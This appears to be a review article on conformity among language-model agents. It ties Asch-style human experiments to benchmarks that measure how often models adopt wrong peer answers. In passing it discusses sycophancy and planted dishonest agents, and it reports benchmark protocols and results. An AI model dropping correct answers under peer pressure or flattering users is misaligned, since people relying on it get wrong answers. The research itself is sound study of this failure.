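# Conformity and social influence among language-model agents

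## What conformity means in a language model, and why it could help or harm

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers increasingly run them as agents, giving a model a role, a task and a record of events, and treating its outputs as choices or actions. Several agents often work on one task and read each other's output. Conformity is an agent's tendency to shift its answers, opinions or actions toward those of the others. The term and many of the experiments come from social psychology.

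In an invented example, an agent is asked whether 1,517 is prime and correctly answers that it is not, because 37 times 41 is 1,517. A fresh copy of the agent gets the same question plus five lines, in which five other agents each say that 1,517 is prime, and it answers "prime". The five are its peers, meaning other agents, real or scripted by an experimenter, whose answers or actions the tested agent can see. The instructions, the question and the peers' answers all appear in the context window, the text a model takes in when it produces an output. The agent sees no faces, and an experimenter can create a group of peers by typing their answers.

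The size of the effect is a difference between two probabilities:

conformity = P(peers' answer | question and peers) − P(peers' answer | question alone)

The subtraction matters, because an agent that would have said "prime" anyway has not conformed to anybody.

### Asch's lines

Most of these experiments are based on a classroom study described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Seven to nine male students sat together and looked at two cards. One card had a single line, and the other had three lines, one of which was the same length as the first. The other two differed from it by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. The students called out which line matched, in seating order. All but one of them were confederates of the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student heard nearly all of them before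 his turn.

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the full counts behind two figures from the experiment that people often confuse. The first is the share of answers on the rigged rounds that were wrong, which was 36.8% across 123 students, against 0.7% in a control group that judged the same lines without hearing anyone. The second is the share of students who went wrong at least once, which was 76%, or 94 of the 123; the other 29 never did. If every student had had the same 36.8% chance of yielding on each round, more than 99% would have yielded at least once in twelve rounds. The students therefore differed a great deal from one another, and 27% of them went wrong eight times or more. The second figure also rises as an experimenter adds rounds, so it is nearly meaningless unless the number of rounds is given with it.

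*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents human nature, objects that accounts of Asch's experiment emphasize the yielding, even though about two thirds of the critical answers were independent. This objection seems fair. Asch's error rate of 36.8% is also fairly high compared with replications. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with five confederates and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when participants were paid for correct answers. They cite an earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average of 25%. They also give an error rate of 35% for a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports that 59% of participants in that same replication conformed at least once, though the two papers disagree about how many people took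 part.

When Asch also varied the size of the group, students made errors on 3.6% of rounds against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger groups, up to fifteen people, kept the rate between 31% and 37%. Whether the group was unanimous mattered more than its size. One ally who gave the right answer cut errors to a quarter of the rate under a unanimous majority. A dissenter whose answer was even more wrong than the majority's also reduced errors, to 9%. When an ally joined the majority halfway through, the student's errors jumped back to about the level expected without an ally.

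### Evidence, approval and the weight of numbers

In interviews afterwards, some students told Asch they had decided that the others must be right. Others said they had gone along so as not to spoil his results. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave these two reasons for conforming the names that researchers still use. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, which leads people to conform in order to fit in or win approval, whatever they believe.

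Deutsch and Gerard tried to remove normative influence. They seated students behind partitions, where they answered by pressing buttons and saw the supposed answers of three others as small lights. Over 24 judgments with rigged group answers, these students averaged 5.92 errors in the group's direction, compared with 7.08 for students sitting face to face with confederates. Privacy reduced errors a little, but they stayed well above the number people make alone, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remaining excess to informational influence.

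Their oddest result came from a third condition. They kept the partitions and buttons but told the students they were a team, and that the five teams with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Average errors doubled to 12.47, even though the reward was for accuracy. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned feeling obliged to the others, and nobody in the comparison group did. The groups were small, and many students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

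Comparing public with private answers is still the usual way to separate the two influences. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out two problems with this method: experimenters have generally compared different people in the two conditions, so individual differences can obscure the result, and answering privately while everyone else answers aloud is itself a strange situation.

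The idea of informational influence applies easily to a language model. Deutsch and Gerard noted that a trusted measuring instrument could sway a person's judgment in this way, with no social pressure involved. Normative influence is harder to apply because it is defined by a motive. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) identify it from behaviour. They give an agent a question with no right answer, such as which fruit to display in a room, and vary whether the prompt describes the vote as named or anonymous. They count any additional conformity under the named vote as normative. The label therefore describes a pattern of responses and leaves open whether anything like a wish for approval lies behind it.

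A separate line of theory concerns how much influence a group exerts, whatever the reason. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, set out social impact theory, in which influence depends on the product of three quantities: the strength of the sources (their status or ability), their immediacy (closeness in space or time) and their number. For number alone they write

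impact = s × N^t, with t less than 1

where N is the number of sources and s the effect of a single one. Because t is below 1, each added person counts for less than the one before. In one test, students on a campus signed "yes" or "no" on a questionnaire that already carried between 1 and 12 signatures on one side. The best fit was 24 × N^0.38, so doubling the signatures raised conformity by about 30%. Asch's own data fit less well. His first opponent had almost no effect and his third had a large one, where the theory predicts the biggest step at the start. Latane and Wolf suggest that his students needed a certain amount of pressure before they would yield at all, which is plausible but came after the fact.

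The three quantities have counterparts in a prompt. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) vary how many answers the agent reads, whether the text attributes them to judges or to children, and whether the agent and its peers belong to the same group.

People also follow what others do when nobody is addressing them. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish descriptive norms, which are perceptions of what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are about what most people approve of. They left handbills on windscreens in a hospital garage and counted the drivers who threw them on the ground. Overall, 41% did so when the garage was already full of litter and 11% when it was clean. When a confederate first dropped a handbill in plain sight, the figures were 54% and 6%. Simple imitation would have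 increased littering in the clean garage too, but the rate there was 14% without the littering confederate and 6% with one, a drop too small to be statistically reliable by itself. Cialdini and colleagues think that the litterer drew drivers' attention to the state of the floor, from which they could tell what people normally did there. An agent could get similar information from a shared log of its peers' past actions.

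### What in a model could produce the same behaviour

One possible cause of conformity is the text that models learn from. People wrote most of it, and when five comments in a row agree, the next one often does too. A model trained to predict such text will learn this pattern.

Training on human approval may also lead a model to conform. After the initial training, developers usually have people compare a model's outputs, then adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. If the raters like being agreed with, this adjustment rewards agreement, and the model could come to agree with anyone whose opinion appears in the prompt.

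The remaining candidate, in-context learning, is not social. It is a model's ability to adapt to examples in the text it is reading, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. If a model reads five English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a sixth English word, it will produce French. Five lines that each answer the question about 1,517 with "prime" look a lot like five worked examples, so the agent may simply be continuing the pattern.

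Bellina and colleagues list training data and approval training among the possible causes and leave the question open. Changing the prompt could help distinguish the explanations. If the prompt attributes the five answers to coin tosses, an agent that is only continuing a pattern should still follow them, while one that treats its peers as evidence should stop. Telling the agent that nobody will see its answer should matter only if approval is involved.

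Approval training is also the usual explanation for sycophancy, which is a model's agreement with its user. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with conformity, but a user gives the instructions and is the sort of person whose ratings shaped the model, while a peer is just another speaker in the transcript, without that standing. Experimenters can unintentionally mix the two. Bito and colleagues place the peers' opinions inside the user's message, so an agent that agrees with the peers could partly be deferring to the user who passed their opinions on.

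### Groups, and what stays afterwards

A group can favour an option that none of its members favoured individually. Individual bias is the preference an agent shows before it meets any peers. Collective bias is a tendency in the group's choices that its members' individual biases do not explain. Researchers have found it in experiments where agents had to agree on a name.

A small difference in how readily agents switch can lead a whole group to the same choice. For example, agents might choose A or B with equal probability when alone, then meet in pairs. An agent holding B that meets an A switches 30% of the time, and an agent holding A that meets a B switches 20% of the time. If x is the share holding A, it grows by roughly 0.1 × x × (1 − x) each round until everyone holds A. Tests of each agent alone would show no preference between A and B.

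Kelman's model of social influence from the 1950s, which he revisits in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), helps explain whether conformity lasts once the peers have gone. Compliance is going along to get a reward or approval, and it lasts only while the influencing party can observe the behaviour. Identification lasts as long as the relationship to the source is in mind. Internalisation is adopting the behaviour because it fits one's own values, and it no longer depends on the source. In Kelman's test, students heard a taped interview about school desegregation, then filled in questionnaires under different conditions. The change in attitude depended on surveillance when the speaker's power came from control over rewards, but appeared with or without surveillance when that power came from credibility.

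*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to agents by moving them from a cooperative game into a new one with strangers. Internalisation here means keeping a norm after the peers and setting that produced it are gone. Unlike Kelman's students, an agent can carry something over from its old group only as text, such as a summary of past events, because reading a prompt doesn't change a model's weights.

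### Why it could go either way

Following peers is often sensible. Suppose the agent is 90% sure from its own working that 1,517 is not prime (odds of 9 to 1), and each peer gets such questions right 70% of the time. If the five peers worked independently, their unanimous "prime" multiplies those odds by (0.3/0.7)^5. That leaves the agent about 12% sure of its own answer, so it should switch, even though the peers are wrong in this case. If the five are instead copies of one model and make the same mistakes, their agreement counts as evidence from only one peer, and the agent should keep its answer with about 79% confidence. The prompt can look identical in both cases.

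An agent that always adopts the majority's answer becomes exactly as accurate as the majority. If the agent was less accurate alone, it makes more beneficial revisions (wrong to right) than harmful ones (right to wrong), and if it was more accurate alone, it makes more harmful ones.

The same thing happens with behaviour. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) hung notes on the doors of 290 Californian households, showing each household's electricity use and the neighbourhood average. Households above the average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, while those below it raised theirs by 0.89. The same message moved both groups toward the average. Adding a hand-drawn smiling face, as a sign of approval, to the notes for below-average households prevented the increase.

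Bellina and colleagues expect conformity to help agents coordinate and form useful shared norms, but also to let errors cascade through a group. Hu and colleagues ask whether designers could exploit conformity by planting a few agents that are always generous. That can work only if the others copy what they see, and anyone who plants a few dishonest agents can rely on the same copying. Latane and Wolf's formula has no term for whether the crowd is right, but conformity will do more good than harm only if something makes agents follow good examples more readily than bad ones. In Asch's classroom, the student's own eyesight helped. He almost never erred when the majority was right, and he still answered correctly nearly two times in three when it was wrong. An agent can check its peers' answers against its own working, for example by calculating 37 times 41.

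## How often agents adopt a wrong majority answer

Agents often give up the answer they would have reached alone once they see what their peers chose. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) used BenchForm to measure how often this happens. BenchForm is a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions taken from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Some of its 13 tasks have answers that follow by logic, such as working out the order of five objects from a few clues. Others are partly a matter of taste, such as which film to recommend to someone who liked a given list of films, so an agent that adopts its peers' answer on these hasn't clearly made a mistake.

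Each agent answers every question under five protocols. In all but the first, six scripted peers answer before the agent does.

- Raw: the agent answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: the peers all give the right answer.
- Wrong Guidance: the peers all give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the agent reads five earlier rounds in which the peers were right, and then they give a wrong answer to the current question.
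- Doubt: the peers were wrong in the five earlier rounds, and then they give the right answer.

Nobody tells the agent which of the earlier answers were right, so it has to work that out for itself. It must also reply with an answer and nothing else, which leaves no room for written reasoning. For the last three protocols, the main measure is

conformity rate = (questions right alone but wrong under the protocol) / (questions right alone)

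The independence rate is the share of questions right alone that the agent also gets right under both Trust and Doubt. These are the results for seven of the twelve models, in percent:

| Model | Right alone | Right under Wrong Guidance | Conformity rate, Wrong Guidance | Conformity rate, Trust | Conformity rate, Doubt | Independence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.2 | 11.0 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 83.7 | 6.1 |
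| Qwen2 7B | 52.9 | 2.8 | 95.1 | 78.7 | 27.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 69.1 | 51.6 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 52.5 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 91.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.1 | 73.7 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 56.8 | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |

The number in most of these names is the model's size in billions of parameters (weights). Within the Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 families, larger models had higher independence rates. GPT-4o conformed more often when its peers had a good record, at 38% under Trust compared with 24% under Wrong Guidance, but some other models conformed less often under Trust.

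The conformity rate has two problems. Under Doubt, the peers are right, so an agent that answers wrongly has rejected them rather than conformed, and the Doubt column and the independence rate therefore mix two failings. The rate also counts any change from right to wrong, whatever the cause. Under Wrong Guidance, where every peer was wrong, Llama 3.1 8B lost 35% of its right answers, but its accuracy hardly changed, so it must have gained nearly as many. Llama 3.1 70B did better with six wrong peers than alone, and worse with six right ones (45%). It seems to have avoided whatever answer its peers chose. The drop in accuracy is a better guide to conformity here, and for GPT-4o it was about 15 percentage points.

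Asking agents whether their peers influenced them is not much help in detecting conformity. Weng and colleagues asked models this question after answers that the researchers had classed as conforming. Llama3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, GPT-4o in 17 of 258 and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260.

They also tried two prompt changes to reduce conformity. One replaces the standard opening instruction, "You are a helpful assistant", with a description of a thoughtful, independent thinker who checks other people's answers and is open to agreeing when they are correct. This raised GPT-4o's independence rate from 55% to 75% and Llama3 70B's from 29% to 40%. The other asks the agent, after it has answered, to re-evaluate its answer using its own knowledge. This raised GPT-4o's independence rate to 85% and Llama3 70B's to 69%, but it also raised Qwen2 72B's conformity rate under Trust from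 31% to 45% and three of the four conformity rates of Llama 3.1 405B. Some of the benefit may come from giving the agent a chance to reason, which the original format did not allow.

These models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to what current models do.

### Wrong peers on easy pictures

BenchForm's questions were hard enough that even the best model missed a quarter of them when answering alone. Bellina and colleagues wanted questions whose answers the agent certainly knew. They tested twelve open models (ones anyone can download) that accept images and have 3 to 34 billion parameters. Each image shows a reference item and two options, A and B, and the agent must say which option matches the reference in line length, square colour or number of dots. Two of the smaller models could not do the line and dot tasks reliably, so they did only the colour task.

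Bellina and colleagues kept only images on which the model, when alone, gave the right answer with a probability of 1. They then added between one and ten wrong replies from earlier participants, such as "I think the answer is B". Because the model must answer with a single letter, they could read its probability of choosing each letter directly from its output. They measured conformity as the probability of the wrong letter, which is zero when the model is alone. This measure therefore avoids BenchForm's problem of agents changing their answers for unrelated reasons.

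In most models, conformity kept rising as the number of wrong peers grew, and in some it came close to 1. In a few of the larger models, it levelled off at three or four peers, as it did among Asch's students. For Qwen2.5 32B, the model used for most of the detailed results, the curves for lines, colours and dots are nearly the same.

Unanimity strongly affected conformity, at least for Qwen2.5 32B on the colour task. Conformity fell markedly when 20% of the replies were right and nearly disappeared when half were.

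Most models also conformed more when told that other participants would see their answer than when told it would stay private. The largest difference was nearly 20%, in Gemma3 27B. Qwen2.5 32B showed a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. These results don't establish whether the models were responding socially or only to the wording of the prompt.

### Who the peers are

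How often an agent adopts a wrong answer depends partly on how the prompt describes the peers who give it. When Bellina and colleagues replaced "participants" with "scientists", "policemen" or "judges", conformity rose by about 15% on average. It fell when the peers were "kids" or "chatbots". The researchers also assigned the agent a nationality, an ethnicity or an arbitrary group letter, and gave its peers either the same label or a different one. Every model conformed more to peers who shared its label, in some cases by around 60%. Peers described as "right here" or answering "right now" had up to about 30% more influence than peers described as metres away or as having answered minutes earlier.

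Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, examined identity more thoroughly. They tested twelve open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions covering a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Each agent first answered alone. It then saw only the questions it had answered correctly, each in a fresh context with answers from seven scripted peers. Their conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the agent adopts the peers' wrong answer. This measure is stricter than BenchForm's because switching to a different wrong answer doesn't count. The models also always gave their most likely output, so chance variation between runs could not produce a change.

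With unlabelled peers, the average conformity rate was 13.3%. Soffer and colleagues then labelled the peers in three ways:

- By family. A Qwen model, for example, reads that it is a Qwen model and that its peers are either all Qwen models or all GPT models. Conformity was 16.4% with the agent's own family and 6.9% with GPT.
- By kind. Conformity was 17.4% when the peers were AI assistants and 11.8% when they were human.
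- By colour. The agent belongs to Group Blue for no stated reason. Conformity was 16.4% with Blue peers and 4.2% with Green ones.

Describing the peers as members of the agent's own family raised conformity by only about three points. Ten of the twelve models conformed more, but the overall increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). It becomes significant when Llama 3.2 3B is excluded. That model conformed to unlabelled peers far more than the others did, and conformed less when they had any label. The drop in conformity for peers labelled as outsiders was larger and clearer, except when the outsiders were human. Soffer and colleagues suggest this exception could arise because models are trained to take human input seriously, or because they already assume unlabelled participants are human.

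Soffer and colleagues adapted a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, in which people conformed on 58% of trials with their own group and 8% with another. The models also conformed more with their own group, but the gap was much smaller.

Labelling the wrong peers as safety-trained or safety-audited, without mentioning the agent's own status, also raised conformity, from 13.3% to 19.6%. Labelling them as lacking that credential lowered it to 6.2%. The agent had no way to check either label.

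When the prompt asked for written reasoning before the answer, conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%. Reasoning also reduced the gap between conformity to peers labelled as the agent's own family and to those labelled as GPT, from 9.5 points to about 3. The remaining difference (8.1% versus 4.7%) is statistically significant in a direct comparison (p = 0.002), so Soffer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning neutralizes the effects of identity seems too strong. They base it on the finding that most labels no longer moved conformity significantly away from the new baseline.

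### Difficulty, accuracy and size

The most consistent finding is that agents conform more when the task is harder. Bellina and colleagues made the colour task harder by bringing the two colours closer together, in ten steps with 50 images each. Conformity rose with difficulty almost without exception, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 for Qwen2.5 32B, even though the model had answered correctly on all of these images when alone. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

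*Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared easy questions, such as which country New York is in, with unanswerable ones, such as what the weather will be on a particular day in 2027. GPT-4 never followed seven wrong peers on the easy questions, but it followed seven peers 99.9% of the time on the unanswerable ones. GPT-3.5 followed them on only 1.2% of the unanswerable questions. Following peers about future weather isn't an error in the usual sense.

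Soffer and colleagues also looked at what predicts conformity across their twelve models. These are the Spearman correlations between conformity and each factor, with p-values in brackets:

| Factor | Answer only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.47 (0.13) | −0.78 (0.003) |
| Model size, with one correct ally | −0.68 (0.02) | −0.85 (<0.001) |
| Accuracy alone | −0.45 (0.14) | −0.66 (0.02) |
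| Accuracy alone, with one correct ally | −0.60 (0.04) | −0.76 (0.004) |
| Accuracy alone, models compared on the same task | +0.15 (0.37) | −0.42 (0.002) |
| Task difficulty, within each model | +0.48 (0.002) | +0.52 (<0.001) |

Across twelve models, larger models conformed less when they reasoned in writing (correlation −0.78). Without reasoning, the correlation was also negative but weaker, and could be due to chance (−0.47, 95% confidence interval −0.82 to +0.15). The estimates are rough with so few models, and this interval includes −0.78, so the results don't show that size matters only when models reason.

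Larger models were also nearly always more accurate, with a correlation of 0.95 between size and accuracy in the answer-only condition. Soffer and colleagues argue that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the tasks. This is plausible, but with only twelve models and such a close correlation, we can't tell whether size or accuracy is responsible.

Model size alone doesn't determine how often an agent adopts a wrong majority answer. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), Qwen3.5 4B adopted the wrong majority answer 8% of the time, and the much larger Qwen3.6 27B did so 39% of the time. The rate was 25% for a Gemma model and 90% for a Llama model.

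Bellina and colleagues disagree with Soffer and colleagues about whether accuracy protects a model at all. They conclude that it does not, because at a given level of difficulty, conformity did not depend significantly on how strongly the model favoured the right answer. Their evidence for this is weak. They measured the strength of a model's preference by the logit of the right answer, which is the raw score that the model gives an option before converting the scores into probabilities. With two options, the conversion is

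P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a is the logit of the right answer and b that of the wrong one. Only the difference a − b matters. A model with logits of 20 and 18 is less sure than one with 12 and 4, though its score for the right answer is higher. A test using the difference might have found the protection that this one missed. Even with the cruder measure, higher scores went with somewhat less conformity on the line and dot tasks, and the results only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.09 and 0.05).

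The two groups also mean different things by a model's performance. Bellina and colleagues kept only images that the model got right, so accuracy did not vary and they were in effect studying confidence. Soffer and colleagues compared models that could solve most of a task with models that could solve much less. More accurate models may therefore tend to conform less, even though perfect accuracy alone does not guarantee that a model will resist the majority. Some of the models in the picture experiments went from never choosing the wrong letter to choosing it almost every time.

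### One correct ally

In Asch's classroom experiment, one ally who gave the right answer cut errors by three quarters. The picture experiments seem to show the same effect, since a small share of right answers was enough to reduce conformity. Liu and colleagues found the reverse on their easy questions, where replacing one of seven wrong peers with a correct one raised conformity in five of seven models. Mixtral 8x7B rose from 1.0% to 36.2%, and Gemini 1.0 Pro from 7.0% to 19.1%. The other three increases were much smaller. GPT-4 stayed at zero, and Claude 3 Opus fell slightly from an already tiny rate.

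Liu and colleagues suggest that seven peers who all get an easy question wrong look like a trick, whereas one dissenter makes the other six look sincere. Consistent with this idea, a peer who said "do not know" also raised conformity in the same five models, although such a peer offers no evidence for the majority's answer. But the right answer was always option A in this experiment, so a model's preference for one letter could have distorted the results.

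BenchForm reports a similar result. Under Trust, changing one of the six wrong peers to a right one raised the conformity rate from 15% to 30% for Llama 3.1 405B and from about 30% to 40% for Qwen2 72B. But Weng and colleagues also reversed the dissenter's record to keep the set-up symmetrical, so the one peer that was now right had been wrong in all the earlier rounds. An agent could reasonably treat that peer's disagreement as evidence for the majority's answer.

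Soffer and colleagues ran the largest direct test, placing the ally fourth among the seven peers. With no labels and no written reasoning, one ally barely changed average conformity (13.3% without and 14.1% with), but the effect varied with model size. Five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters conformed more, and Qwen2.5 7B rose by nearly ten percentage points. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less, by between 0.6 and 3.5 points. With more allies, conformity in these larger models fell steadily to almost nothing. The smaller models kept giving the wrong answer until the allies nearly outnumbered the peers who gave it.

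This partly explains the disagreement. Bellina and colleagues tested broken unanimity on a model with 32 billion parameters, and the smallest share of right answers they tried was 20%, or two peers in ten. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, an ally pushed every model toward the majority except two of the most capable. Capable models probably benefit from an ally, though less than people do, unless something in the prompt discredits the ally.

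A different group label is enough to discredit an ally who gives the right answer. When the wrong majority shared the agent's label and the ally did not, average conformity rose from 16.7% with no ally to 21.4%. Conformity was 17.4% when seven AI assistants gave the wrong answer, and 20.0% when a human giving the right answer replaced one of them. An agent reading comments from several AI reviewers and one human could likewise side with the AI reviewers when only the human is right. With written reasoning, the human ally instead reduced conformity slightly, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

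### Models from late 2026

Most of the models so far are small or old. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent ones in October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They used ten sentences, each with a missing word. Each model first filled each gap 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose between four options 100 times alone, and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked a particular word. That word was always the one in the tested pair that the model had chosen less often alone.

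All six models shifted toward the participants' word when it was plausible. If the word was not the model's most frequent choice but had appeared in at least 5% of its attempts alone, ten participants raised its share by an average of 49 percentage points, ranging from 33 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average shift was 30 points for words the model had never offered but that were close in meaning to its most frequent choice, and zero for words with a very different meaning. One of the sentences describes what a student feels on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam. GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" when alone, but chose "anxiety" 96% of the time after five participants had. It never chose "excitement", however many participants did.

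The average shift toward the group's answer grew with the number of participants up to five, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. GPT-6 Sol shifted less with ten participants than with five. Some shifts were away from the group. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose "deserted" over "empty" 43% of the time when alone, but almost never after five participants had chosen "deserted".

Despite the large shifts, these results give little sign that the models adopt wrong answers. "Anxiety" is a good word for how Anna feels, so choosing it is hardly a mistake. Words with a very different meaning clearly didn't fit, and no model moved significantly toward one in any of the 60 tests that set such a word against the model's favourite. However, ten sentences are a narrow basis for judging how these models would behave on a hard problem, where a wrong answer can look as plausible as the right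 one. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suggest that a few agents could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

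## What agents are responding to when they follow peers

When an agent abandons its own answer for its peers' answer, it may be responding to social pressure, treating their answers as evidence, or just repeating an answer that appears several times in the prompt. It may also recognise a famous experiment from its training data and reproduce the known result. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part of the prompt at a time.

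### Removing the speakers

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, kept the wrong answer in the prompt and deleted the people. A model answers a multiple-choice question, reads a block of six lines, and answers the same question again. In the speaker-free version, every line is "The answer is B" or the like, under a heading that mentions no person or group. In other versions the same answer comes from numbered people, from named people who sound conversational ("Alice: I'm fairly sure"), or from a panel of expert professors. The wrong answer is always the one that the model itself rated most likely after the right one. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters took the test on seven sets of questions. These are the shares of initially right answers that the models got wrong the second time, in percent:

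| Text before the second answer | Lines give the wrong answer | Lines give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No speaker | 66.5 | 25.7 |
| Numbered people | 57.4 | 24.8 |
| Named people | 66.8 | 16.2 |
| Expert panel | 79.4 | 15.7 |

When the prompt only asked them to double-check, the models lost 10.3% of their right answers. After subtracting that baseline, the lines with no speaker had 81% of the effect of lines attributed to the expert panel. They had as much effect as lines attributed to named people and more than lines attributed to numbered people.

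The last column complicates this result, because models lost a quarter of their right answers even after reading six speaker-free lines that confirmed those answers. Some of the loss in the middle column must therefore come from the presence of an odd block of text rather than from following what it says. Subtracting the last column from the middle one leaves 41 points for the speaker-free lines, 33 for numbered people, 51 for named people and 64 for experts. By this crude measure, the speaker-free lines have about two thirds of the experts' effect, and named peers have somewhat more effect than lines with no speaker. The average probability that moved onto the wrong option gives the same order: 0.21 with no speaker, 0.20 with numbered people, 0.29 with named people and 0.37 with experts.

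Six differently phrased lines caused as large a loss as six identical ones, so the effect doesn't depend on exact wording. The loss fell to 15% when the lines named an option E on a question that stopped at D, so the effect depends largely on naming a real option. With the options hidden, the two models tested lost 75% of their right answers, though they lost about 49% when only asked to double-check.

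Most conformity benchmarks, including BenchForm and the picture experiments of Bellina and colleagues, lack a speaker-free version. They measure how often an agent goes wrong after reading peers' answers, which matters to anyone running a group of agents, but they can't show that it went wrong because the answers came from peers. Comparisons that keep the answers fixed and change only who gives them, such as Soffer and colleagues' comparison of group labels, are better evidence of that. Hu and Qu recommend reporting the double-check rate, the speaker-free rate and the rate with speakers separately. Their 66.5% can't be assumed to hold for current frontier models, which are far larger than the ones they tested. However, the speaker-free effect grew with size across their three Qwen models, from 62% to 92%.

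### Copying or weighing evidence

Repeating a statement with no named speaker made it less persuasive to the two models that Hu and Qu tested for this, which suggests that the models don't just repeat what is in front of them. They lost 92% of their right answers after seeing one such line and 75% after seeing six identical ones. They lost 51% when one named speaker made the statement and 63% when six different speakers did. Hu and Qu suggest that a lone statement looks like a useful cue while six identical ones look like tampering. Whatever the reason, the models do not seem to count independent witnesses, since one unattributed line swayed them more than six speakers did.

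Telling models that the answers came from coin tosses would separate copying from the use of evidence. Hu and Qu ran a similar test, in which they kept six identical lines and changed only a clause about where the text came from. The same two models lost 99% of their right answers when the source was a retrieved reference, 92% when it was a person, 85% when it was a database, and 52% when the prompt called the text an unrelated random string. If the models were only copying, the random-string label would not have lowered the loss rate. If they were using the evidence sensibly, the rate would have fallen to near their double-check rate of about 8%. The observed 52% is roughly in the middle, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

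Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a formula for how a model combines an outside answer with its own opinion. If q(y) is the probability that a model gives to answer y beforehand, and p(y) the probability afterwards, then

p(y) ∝ q(y)^w × exp(t(y))

where t(y) is the push from outside, which is zero for every answer except the proposed one, and w is the weight on the model's earlier opinion. Bayes' rule, the standard for rational updating, gives w = 1. In arithmetic tests on nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to what they already thought.

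One of their examples is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model favours 127 over 137 by 10 to 1 and over 138 by 900 to 1, and that a peer proposing an answer multiplies that answer's odds by 5. A rational model keeps 127 in both cases. With w = 0.4, the model's initial odds shrink to 2.5 to 1 and 15 to 1. The peer's answer then makes 137 the favourite by 2 to 1, while 138 still loses by 3 to 1. On this account, peers are most persuasive when they make a mistake the model was already inclined to make. This is a problem for groups built from copies of one model, which tend to be inclined to the same mistakes.

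The sentence-completion tests by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou fit this pattern, since the models shifted toward plausible words and ignored implausible ones. For words with a partly similar meaning, the average shift with ten participants was 24 points. Models also shifted toward words they had never offered, which Rajasekaran and Vasileiou describe as closer to normative influence. The formula accounts for this shift without social pressure, because a word that never came up in 100 attempts can still have a small probability.

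*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) adds two findings from 23 open models that also favour the evidence account. Peers who gave a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive than peers who gave only an answer, and peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive. On short factual questions without answer options, the models gave up 74% of their right answers when peers gave a reason, 71% when peers gave only an answer, and 58% when peers claimed to be certain. The models also gave in more when they were less able to check the answer, adopting the peers' wrong answer more often when it was a number (78%) or a date (74%) than when it was a person's name (60%).

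The models are still not careful judges of evidence. Kawada and Kellis asked models in a separate step whether a proposed answer was valid, then let them use it. On logic problems, the models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check. Arbitrary labels such as Group Blue and Group Green also changed how often agents followed a majority.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested whether models favor their own evidence or the group's by giving them cases where the two were equally strong but pointed in opposite directions. The models leaned toward their own evidence in an investment task with low uncertainty and a medical task with medium uncertainty, and toward the group's in a legal task with high uncertainty. The paper takes the legal result as a sign of normative influence. It could equally be a sign of poor weighing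 of evidence, since a model that gives too little weight to its own evidence would also lean toward the group.

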